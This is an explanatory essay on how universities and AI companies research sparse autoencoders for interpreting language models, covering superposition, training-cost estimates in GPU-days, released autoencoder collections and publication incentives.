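# University research on sparse autoencoders: limited computing, open models and publication incentives

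## What sparse autoencoders are, and who studies them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to interpret a larger one. The larger one is usually a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Between the input text and the prediction, a language model computes long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder represents each list as a combination of a few parts from a large set, and researchers hope that each part stands for one recognisable concept. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what neural networks do by examining their internal workings.

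Research on the method grew quickly from autumn 2023, when a small group outside the big companies and a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published similar results within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies. Universities and AI companies have both contributed, but the companies have far more computing power and can examine the insides of their own models, while academics' careers depend on publishing. It is unclear how much these conditions explain the differences in the work they have produced.

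### Activations and superposition

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer, or stage of processing, for one token. In Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download), the list that passes from layer to layer has 512 entries. In some layers, each number is the output of a single artificial neuron. Attempts to work out what each neuron responds to rarely succeed. For example, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

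The favoured explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has numbers to store them in by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across all the numbers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in a tiny network in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a joint paper from Anthropic and Harvard. They gave the network five features (their word for concepts or properties of the input) and only two numbers to hold them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

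Directions that are not at right angles interfere with each other, so one active feature looks faintly like several others. If features are rare, they are seldom active together, and the interference is worth accepting. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. It is less certain that large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their toy results carry over, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still listed it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true or merely convenient.

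### The autoencoder and its loss

If only a few concepts are active at once, an activation is roughly the sum of a few directions, and one can try to recover those directions from a large pile of activations. An autoencoder does this in two steps. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used on Pythia models, the steps are

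$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c.$$

The first is the encoder. It takes an activation $x$, compares it with each row of the matrix $M$, adds an adjustment $b$, and replaces every negative result with zero (that is all ReLU does). The numbers in $c$ are the values of the latents, the units of the autoencoder, and the number of latents is its width. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its value. Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices for the two steps, but the idea is the same. Training adjusts the parameters to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

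$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every latent in use, at a rate $\alpha$ that the researcher picks. Training does not specify which concepts the latents should represent. People or language models label the latents afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. Because a latent may not match the concept it is labeled with, careful authors use "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the concept.

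In a made-up example with two-number activations and three concepts, French text has the direction (1, 0), law (−0.6, 0.8) and sport (−0.6, −0.8). The first number alone cannot separate law from sport, because it is −0.6 in both directions, which is the same problem as with the puzzling neuron. An autoencoder of width three has already found these directions, with $b = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. A legal text produces the activation (−1.2, 1.6), twice the law direction. The encoder compares this activation with each direction and gets −1.2 for French, 2 for law and −0.56 for sport. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, leaving (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns (−1.2, 1.6), so the error is zero and the loss is just the penalty, 0.2.

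The latent values (1.2, 3, 1) would also rebuild the activation exactly, but they would suggest that the text concerns all three subjects. Their penalty is 0.52, which steers training away from them. The penalty also favors shrinking the correct value. If $b$ is −0.05 for the law latent, its value falls from 2 to 1.95. The squared error rises to 0.0025 and the penalty drops to 0.195, for a total of 0.1975, which is lower than the 0.2 for the correct value. Lamsiyah and colleagues note this shrinkage, and several later designs are intended to remove it.

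Suppose a legal text in French has French at strength 1 and law at 2. The activation is (−0.2, 1.6), and with $b$ back at zero the encoder produces (0, 1.4, 0), which misses French entirely. The squared error is 0.64 and the loss 0.78, although the correct values (1, 2, 0) would give a loss of only 0.3. A one-step encoder with these weights cannot find those values. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and more room between directions, but reconstruction error persists there too, and Sharkey and colleagues put it first among the method's practical failings. Wider autoencoders reduce the error but need more computing, and each layer needs its own autoencoder, typically with more parameters than the layer it describes.

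### What it takes to call one useful

A low loss does not show that the latents mean anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory. Researchers have therefore relied on comparisons, in which a few terms recur. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a chosen concept directly in the activations. Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. A downstream task is a practical job, such as detecting harmful requests, used to test whether a tool is useful. A baseline is the simpler method that the tool has to outperform on that task.

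Whether a sparse autoencoder looks useful can depend on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compared their autoencoder's latents with random directions and standard statistical decompositions, scoring each on how well a written description predicted when it would be active. The autoencoder's latents scored clearly higher in early layers but barely higher in the last one. For controlling a model's output, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering a Llama model (an open-weight model from Meta) towards a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to autoencoder latents scored 42.3. The two settings used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the autoencoder alone, but it shows why a paper that omits the simpler method is weak evidence for autoencoders.

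Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recount how critics attacked academic language researchers' early work on probes for lacking proper baselines. Some probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the same criticisms apply to sparse autoencoders. A university researcher from that field would already know the objection.

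### Who does the work

University groups are teams whose lead authors work at a university, often doctoral students and their supervisors. Frontier companies (here mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) train the most capable models and have full access to their internals, so OpenAI could fit an autoencoder with 16 million latents to GPT-4. They can also publish where they like. Bricken and colleagues' paper, for example, appeared on Anthropic's own site.

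Nonprofits sit between the two. EleutherAI began as an online community that built open language models, became a research institute in 2023, and released the Pythia models that Cunningham and colleagues studied. Among mentoring programmes, MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the most relevant here. It pairs fellows with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller organisations, and counts more than 215 publications in four years. For its twelve-week round in early 2027, MATS offered fellows on technical projects up to $16,000 a month for computing, on top of a stipend. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning.

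These categories overlap. Cunningham and colleagues list affiliations with EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, another nonprofit, none of which is a frontier company or a conventional university department. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, of whom nine list a university, five a frontier company, and the rest nonprofits, start-ups or MATS itself. Such mixing is unusual in AI as a whole. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of preprints from 2021 to 2025, found that academics and industry researchers wrote together far less often than random pairing would produce. Interpretability, or perhaps only its best-known papers, may be an exception.

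Affiliations are a poor guide to who chose the research question. A doctoral student might spend a summer with a Google DeepMind mentor, use the programme's computing budget, and publish under the university's name. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined joint papers at two leading conferences and found that most first authors were academics, so counting papers by first author would credit universities with a good deal of work that companies helped to shape. Labelling joint work as joint is more accurate, but it leaves fewer purely academic or purely corporate papers to compare.

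### How conferences choose papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, such as ICLR and NeurIPS, rather than in journals. Three or four reviewers score each submission, the authors reply, and reviewers may revise their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the scores and replies. ICLR (2026) reports that it accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions for that year's meeting, or 27.4%. Reviewers must judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the work adds new knowledge of value to the community, which ICLR tells them does not require a record-breaking result.

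Peer review is noisy. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a simulation to the first-round scores for ICLR 2027. In the simulation, a paper that would rank in the top tenth over many independent reviews still had a one-in-four chance of rejection, and a second panel of reviewers would have accepted only 47% of the papers the first panel accepted. These are model figures based on scores before any discussion, but NeurIPS found similar inconsistency when it sent 882 papers to two separate committees in 2021, and discussion barely brought the committees' scores closer together.

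Sankaralingam (2025) points out in *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review*, a polemic against the present system, that acceptance at a top conference is the signal computer science uses for hiring, tenure, awards and funding. Lucky and unlucky decisions roughly cancel out for the head of a large lab, but not for a student with a handful of papers. The student therefore has good reason to write papers whose contribution a hurried reviewer can see at once.

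### Three explanations and a rival

Limited computing is one explanation for what universities produced. If money for processors is the constraint, university papers should use small models, involve few large training runs, and leave questions about very wide autoencoders to the companies. Small models alone would not prove this, because Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic chose a single-layer model in 2023 even though the company could afford a larger one. The scale of the training run is probably better evidence. Bricken and colleagues used their computing on data, training on 8 billion activations, while Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million for one of their main experiments.

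Universities are also limited by access to models, which is a separate problem from limited computing. Outsiders cannot buy the activations of a closed model at any price, so academics can study only open-weight models. Those who cannot train their own autoencoders depend on ones that others have released, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. We would therefore expect papers to cluster on a few models, move when a new release appears, and inherit the weaknesses of the released autoencoders. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat data had them. A group using a general-text release could easily blame the method for a failure caused by the training data. Releases also reduce the computing that academics need, so as more appear, access should account for more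 of what limits universities.

The third explanation is publication rewards. These should produce many named variants of the autoencoder, each scoring better than the last, and few replications or small confirmations. They should also produce sharp, quotable negative results, which are findings that a method does not do what people hoped or does no better than a baseline. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines include a special category for negative results and require them to contradict a popularly held understanding, which gives authors a motive to present a modestly disappointing result as overturning a common belief. However, the older academic habit of demanding baselines would lead to many of the same critical papers even without careerism.

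A shortage of computing can also become a reason for reviewers to reject a paper. In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use rankings of language models, one researcher described reviewers asking why a paper had not used larger models, which academics could not afford to run. A student might sensibly move to a question where model size does not come up.

Fashion is a rival explanation to limited computing, open models and publication incentives. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that whatever Anthropic works on often becomes a focus for the field, and that its 2023 results set off a "flurry" of further papers. Their list includes work from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, so the interest was not confined to people who were short of money or needed a conference paper. If fashion explains most of this research, universities and companies should have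 taken up the same topics at about the same time and dropped them together, whatever their budgets. A lasting difference in the questions they asked would be harder to explain by fashion.

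## How much computing universities have, and what an autoencoder costs to train

Researchers train sparse autoencoders on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. A common one at universities is Nvidia's A100, which cost about $19,000 in 2024. Limited computing can explain gaps in university research only if the missing projects needed more GPUs than academics could get. Surveys show roughly how much computing academics had, and how much the projects needed can be roughly estimated.

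### What academics could use

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed academic AI researchers over three weeks in April 2024. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could keep four for weeks, or get 8 to 16 for days. Most (85%) had no budget to rent computing from cloud companies, and 66% rated their institution's computing cluster 3 out of 5 or lower. One respondent described waits of up to two or three days for a GPU, and another said waits were much longer before deadlines.

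The survey had only 50 replies, so each person counts for two percentage points. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and people unhappy with their cluster may have been more likely to answer. The survey covered AI researchers in general rather than interpretability researchers specifically, although 57% said they used GPUs to analyse models, which is close to what interpretability researchers do. Resources also varied widely around the typical figure. One professor's liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs in a single machine, while a Swiss respondent was expecting a national pool of 10,000 H100s, the A100's faster successor.

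*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, of 312 language-processing researchers, but its data are from July 2021, before ChatGPT and the current wave of autoencoder research. Of the respondents who gave a number, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs. Of all respondents, 57.4% had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year because they lacked computing.

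About a quarter of these respondents worked in industry. Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between industry and academia, but 15 people had access to 85.6% of all the GPUs reported. So an ordinary company researcher in 2021 might have been about as constrained as an academic. But this is weak evidence about Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because a frontier company is the kind of outlier that the survey found.

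At a US National Science Foundation workshop in May 2024, David Bau of Northeastern University, who also directs the shared research service NDIF, described the computing available to his interpretability lab (Gil and Jha, 2024, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*). Each researcher had roughly one GPU with 48 GB of memory. For larger experiments they used a handful of shared university machines with eight A100s each, and for still larger ones, nonprofit clusters with dozens of such machines. A group at the University of Texas at Dallas had six older or smaller GPUs, and at Carnegie Mellon's language institute more than 200 active users shared just over 400. Bau's lab was not unusually poor or rich by these standards, though it could use the nonprofit clusters when the university's machines were too small.

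Recent studies of researchers' computing resources mostly count the hardware that papers mention. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers from 2022 to 2024. They also surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics, whose most common answer was one to four GPUs. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found that 35.9% of language-processing papers from 2025 with a stated GPU count used one or two, and only 11.7% used nine or more. The median theoretical speed of the hardware equalled four A100s, up from less than a third of one A100 in 2020. Papers involving industry reported 84.8% more capacity than others, after allowing for year, topic and conference.

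GPU counts are a crude measure of computing because they leave out how long the GPUs ran. Papers also often understate them. Hao and colleagues could compare 140 papers with their authors' own answers, and in 46% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Still, a count of four GPUs is strikingly common.

Newer surveys of the computing academics can use, rather than what they report using, are hard to find. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relies on the April 2024 survey for the typical academic. It reports that a US government pilot programme for sharing AI computing supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Across shared national machines more generally, about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023 came from the most research-intensive universities. In Australia, *Institutional Research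 Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of university clusters, or about one for every three users.

Some researchers doubt that computing is the main obstacle. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed US AI researchers about their projects and challenges, and describe the answers as contrary to the popular view that it is. But a general survey can't settle whether computing is the main obstacle for research on autoencoders, because the cost of training one depends heavily on the kind of autoencoder.

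### The cost of one autoencoder

Training an autoencoder involves both running the language model on text to produce activations and fitting the autoencoder to those activations.

Suppose an activation has $d$ numbers and the autoencoder has width $M$. The encoder and the decoder each contain about $d \times M$ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter needs about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) to rebuild the activation, and about four more to work out how to adjust it. The autoencoder's share of the cost per token is therefore

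$$6 \times (2 \times d \times M) = 12\,dM.$$

The language model's weights stay fixed while the autoencoder trains, so running the model takes only about two operations per parameter per token. If the autoencoder is trained on a middle layer, researchers can skip the layers after it, which saves about half of that computation.

Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models are a good test case because *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained the autoencoders it released for them. The narrowest autoencoders have 16,384 latents and were trained on 4 billion tokens, while the widest have 1,048,576 latents and were trained on 16 billion. Each activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B.

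Training the narrow autoencoder on the smaller model takes $12\,dM$ operations per token, or about 450 million. Running the text through half of the 2.6-billion-parameter model takes about 2.6 billion operations per token, almost six times as many. Over 4 billion tokens, the two jobs together need about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

An A100 can in theory do 310 trillion operations a second, but real programs never reach that speed. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% of the theoretical speed of Google's own chips for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents. If we assume 40% for the A100, the narrow autoencoder takes 1.1 GPU-days, or 1.1 days on one GPU. Four GPUs could finish it in about seven hours.

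The million-latent autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B has 64 times as many latents as the narrow one, each connected to a longer activation, and trains on four times as many tokens. Training the autoencoder itself takes about 67 GPU-days, 400 times as much as the narrow one. Running the language model adds another 13, for a total of about 81.

The wide autoencoder also doesn't fit on one A100 GPU during training. It has 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model it describes. With the 32-bit numbers that Lieberum and colleagues used, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter: four for the parameter, four for its latest adjustment and eight for running averages of past adjustments. That makes 120 GB for the wide autoencoder and 1.2 GB for the narrow one. The largest A100 has 80 GB, so researchers would have to split the wide autoencoder across GPUs, which takes extra programming and fast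 connections between them.

Covering every layer multiplies the training compute again. If $A$ is the compute needed to run the model once over the text, $T$ the compute needed to train one autoencoder and $L$ the number of layers, the total is $A + LT$. The estimates below assume the same 40% efficiency and one autoencoder per layer.

| Autoencoder and model | Layers covered | Tokens | A100 GPU-days | Time on four A100s |
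|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents, Gemma 2 2B | one, in the middle | 4 billion | 1.1 | 7 hours |
| 16,384 latents, Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | 4 billion | 6.3 | 1.6 days |
| 131,072 latents, Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | 8 billion | 190 | 7 weeks |
| 1,048,576 latents, Gemma 2 9B | one, in the middle | 16 billion | 81 | 3 weeks |
| 1,048,576 latents, Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | 16 billion | 2,900 | 2 years |

The all-layer rows are optimistic because they assume that the model processes the text only once. That requires either training all the autoencoders together or saving the activations, as Google DeepMind did. Activations from 8 billion tokens at a single point in Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes of disk (roughly 110,000 GB), and the whole project used about 200 times as much. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than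 producing them again, but only groups with enough disk space can do this.

Even Google DeepMind trained million-latent autoencoders at only three layers of each model. It also trained narrower ones at three points within every layer of both models, with several versions of each at different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues put the total computing at over 20% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. By the same arithmetic as above, that is nearly 6,000 GPU-days, or four years on four A100s.

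### What real runs cost

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues finished a typical training run in under an hour on one A40, a less powerful chip than the A100, using 5 to 50 million activations. Later runs were larger. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours per autoencoder on one A100. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports 6 to 12 hours on one A100, using 400 million tokens, for a variant that compares two or three snapshots of a language model from different stages of its training.

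*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) provides a check on the estimates. The study trained 30 autoencoders on each of three models, with about 500 million tokens per autoencoder, using two A800s (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market). The 30 for Gemma 2 2B took 34 GPU-hours in total, and the 30 for Gemma 2 9B took 120. Their file sizes suggest about 16,000 latents each. If they were all trained on middle layers and shared one pass of the text through the model, the formula predicts only about 18 and 34 GPU-hours. Real training therefore seems to take two to four times as much GPU time as the table suggests, at least with ordinary research code.

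That fits with what Khandelwal and colleagues found when training whole language models. With off-the-shelf code, training took about six times as long as the chip's advertised speed implied, and assuming that chips reach 40% of that speed accounts for only a factor of 2.5. They made training 4.3 times faster on average by searching through combinations of efficiency methods. Such tuning takes time and skill, and Gil and Jha report that graduate students in many university groups already have to maintain the machines.

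The computing required can also vary for less obvious reasons. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes two autoencoders trained on the same 80 GB of text, each with 64 times as many latents as the activation has numbers. The one for the language model Qwen3-1.7B took 116 A100-hours, while the one for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 352. Model size can't explain that difference, so any estimate of this kind could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

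### Cheaper ways to train

University groups have found several ways to reduce the computing they need to train autoencoders. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) started each new autoencoder from one they had already trained on a nearby layer, because neighbouring layers of a language model hold similar information. This works whether the earlier autoencoder was trained on a layer before or after the new one, but less well as the layers get further apart.

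Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), from the University of Milan-Bicocca and the London School of Economics, then tried training fewer autoencoders. In *Group-SAE*, they measured the angles between activations at different layers, grouped similar layers and trained one autoencoder per group. With $G$ groups, the computation required falls from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$. On three Pythia models, this saved between 42.5% and 53.7% of the operations.

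The reconstructions were slightly worse than with one autoencoder per layer. But grouping did better in the fairer comparison, against narrower autoencoders on every layer that used the same total computing. Putting the reconstructions into Pythia-1B raised its prediction error by 6.4% with grouping and 8.1% with the narrower autoencoders. Dividing the layers into evenly spaced groups gave 6.6%, so most of the benefit came from sharing autoencoders and not from measuring angles. The saving also depends on how much of the computing goes to training the autoencoders. For the all-layer projects in the table, halving the number of autoencoders would save about a third of the computing with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and almost half with a million on Gemma 2 9B.

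Chen, Engels and Tegmark, in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, adjusted the language model to suit the autoencoder, rather than the reverse. A model predicts text less well when an autoencoder's reconstructions replace its real activations. Training the autoencoder on its effect on the model's predictions can reduce this damage, but it requires many calculations backwards through the model, which take a lot of computing. The three MIT researchers instead froze a finished autoencoder and used low-rank adaptation, a standard method that adds a small set of corrections to a model. They needed only 15 million tokens, and the corrections amounted to at most 3% of the model's parameters. This removed 30% to 55% of the damage to predictions. On a Gemma model, it matched the results of the slower training method 3 to 20 times faster. The drawback is that the researcher then studies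 a slightly different model from the one people use.

Researchers can also train an autoencoder on a small model and transfer it to a bigger one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues found in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* that a simple mapping between two models' activations can transfer an autoencoder's weights from one model to the other. Two of them, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick, had also worked on the April 2024 survey of academic computing.

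These methods let researchers do more with a modest budget, but three of the four start from an already trained autoencoder, so the methods help most when a good one exists. They also don't solve the memory problem for very wide autoencoders.

### How much data is enough

Using less data would be simpler than any of this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) tests how far the training data can be reduced. The team, from the Indian Institute of Science and the University of Virginia, with one member also at IBM, trained four kinds of autoencoder on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million.

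Reconstruction with 25 and 50 million training tokens was generally very close to reconstruction with 500 million, and with 5 million it was only modestly worse. Scores for finding a chosen concept in a single latent were also close. Other benchmark scores varied more, especially on a test of removing knowledge from the model, but they didn't rise steadily with more data, and autoencoders trained on less data sometimes scored better. For many benchmark purposes, a group could apparently use a tenth of the data and lose little.

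Most latents from the small runs, however, had no close match in the 500-million-token version. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent from a small run with its best counterpart in that version. They counted the two as the same only if their directions were closely aligned in both the encoder and the decoder (a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical). For one popular design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents passed at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. An older design did better, rising from 28% to 47%.

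A looser match can be misleading. One latent from a 5-million-token run activated on medical words, particularly those about cancer. Its counterpart in the 500-million-token run, which was only moderately aligned with it, activated on mathematical expressions and code snippets. A researcher who published a claim about a "cancer latent" from the shorter run would have trouble finding it in the longer one.

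Some of this mismatch may be unrelated to the amount of data, because autoencoders can differ between runs even on identical data. But the steady improvement from 5 to 50 million tokens suggests that data matters too. It is unclear how much further the matches would improve at the 4 to 16 billion tokens that Google DeepMind used.

The financial saving is also less certain than the headline result suggests. In this experiment, the researchers ran the language model to produce all the activations, then threw most of them away. Producing the activations takes most of the computing for a narrow autoencoder, so a group would save much money only by running the model on less text. That would probably work about as well, but the researchers tested something slightly different.

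### What fitted on four GPUs

A study usually needs more than one training run. Suppose a group wants five levels of sparsity and three repeats of each, to see whether the results are stable. For the narrow autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, these 15 runs take about 3.5 GPU-days if they share activations, which is less than a day on four A100s. For the million-latent autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, they take about 1,000 GPU-days, or more than eight months on the same hardware. If real code is two to four times slower, the eight months become roughly one and a half to three years.

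Testing autoencoders can take more computing time than training them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training 16 autoencoders on a language model took about 84 hours on an H100, while running benchmarks on them at many stages of training took 500 to 650 hours. The paper puts the whole project at two to three times the itemised total, or between two and four weeks on four H100s. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied a relative of the autoencoder that predicts what one part of a model will output from its input. The published experiments alone took 1,000 to 1,200 hours on an H200, a newer chip than the H100, or 10 to 13 days on four of them. A well-equipped university group could do projects like these, but they would have been difficult for someone with four A100s for a few days.

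On a typical 2024 budget, a student could therefore train dozens of narrow autoencoders on a single layer of a model with 2 billion parameters, and probably one with 9 billion, and compare them with simpler methods. The student could also cover every layer of a small model and repeat most published work at that scale. If universities rarely replicated such results, a lack of GPUs does not explain it well.

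The same budget ruled out systematic work on very wide autoencoders, or on every layer of a larger model. A single run with a million latents was borderline. Khandelwal and colleagues found that reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years cost about 650,000 dollars, or a little under two dollars per GPU-hour. At that rate, the run's 81 GPU-days would cost about 3,600 dollars, or perhaps 7,000 to 14,000 with less efficient code. A research grant could cover that, though most of the academics they surveyed had no cloud budget. But little money would have been left to repeat the run if it failed, or to check whether a second run produced the same latents.

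## Counts of papers: which models and autoencoders researchers use

Under the access explanation, university papers should cluster on a few open models and released autoencoders. The best check would be a list of every paper on the subject with its language model, its autoencoder and its authors' employers. Nobody seems to have published such a list, but some partial counts exist.

### Which models interpretability researchers studied

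The best-known count covers interpretability as a whole. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) started with the 411 works cited in a recent survey of the field. They excluded papers without experiments, papers from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or models without the transformer design that nearly all language models share. This left 184 papers. For each one, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

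Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that reached 40%. Meta released its first Llama models that month, and better open models followed, so a shortage of capable models can't fully explain the result. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

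Counting each paper by its largest model overstates the use of large models, since a paper with one check on a 70-billion-parameter model and everything else on a tiny one counts as a large-model paper. Other choices are less reliable. Some older models had no MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated one from models of similar size. The sample contains only papers that one survey's authors knew of and chose to cite. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also used the gap to argue for a service they were introducing for studying large models.

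The count is now mainly of historical interest. Few of the 184 papers could have used the autoencoders released from mid-2024 onwards. The 40% line is also outdated, because Gemma 2 2B answers about half of the MMLU questions correctly. Repeating the count today would show a big improvement even if everyone still studied models with two billion parameters.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a later systematic review of research on what language models know about syntax, sorts its 140 mechanistic papers by method, by the stage of training and the scale at which researchers looked, and by whether they intervened in the model, but not by model size. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much research still uses small models and simplified tasks, but this is an informed judgement, not a count.

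### The main releases

When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope in 2024, they wrote that the high cost of training a full set of autoencoders was limiting research outside industry. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 including versions that differ only in sparsity. Nearly all of the 400 are for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The release covers only three layers each of the larger Gemma 2 27B and the chat version of the 9B model.

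In the same year, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai showed that a university could also produce a full set of autoencoders. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, covering every layer at widths of about 32,000 and 128,000, partly so that other groups would not have to train the same ones again. By the same arithmetic as for Gemma Scope, training the set would take nearly 100 A100-days per billion tokens, even with efficient code. That is far beyond a typical student's budget, but a large academic lab with a good cluster could manage it.

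*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders to the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has autoencoders with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and four layers of each model have more sizes, up to about a million. The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but predict an output from an input, and tools that span several layers. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. The first release needed roughly a fifth of that storage.

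The biggest practical change in Gemma Scope 2 may be the chat versions. The first Gemma Scope offered mostly autoencoders trained on general text, which are weak on refusals. In Gemma Scope 2, every autoencoder also has a version trained further on conversations with the chat model. Academics could now study refusals in a model this size without first training an autoencoder.

Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) was the large release of that year. It covers several models in the company's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Daily Pac's *Qwen AI Releases Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists 14 sets of autoencoders for seven models, with the non-mixture-of-experts models ranging from 1.7 billion to 27 billion parameters.

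Some releases accompany a single paper, such as *REINS-SAE*, for a 2026 paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP. It has an autoencoder with 20,480 latents for each of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B. By the same arithmetic, training a set like this takes only about 2.6 A100-days per billion tokens, so academics don't have to depend on the big releases for a model of this size.

Most groups still depend on others to train autoencoders for larger models, and those releases may not continue. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had already deprioritised basic research on autoencoders but hoped the release would be useful to others.

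### Running models on someone else's machines

Researchers who use a released autoencoder don't have to train their own, but they still have to run the language model. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, so they would need at least eleven of the largest A100s just to hold it.

NDIF, the shared service that David Bau directs, keeps models loaded on its own machines for researchers to use remotely. A researcher writes a short program with NNsight, a free software library, to specify which activations to read or change. NNsight records these steps instead of running them immediately and sends them to NDIF, which inserts them into the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. Users take turns on the same copy of the model, so they don't each have to load their own. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, three lines of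 code set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, which changed the model's output from "truth" to "lie".

In speed tests of NNsight, working remotely added a roughly constant delay, while the time needed to load a model on one's own hardware grew with the model's size. The remote service was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more, but for smaller models it was no faster than a researcher's own GPU. NNsight was also no faster than competing libraries when run locally, so the time saved came from sharing the machines.

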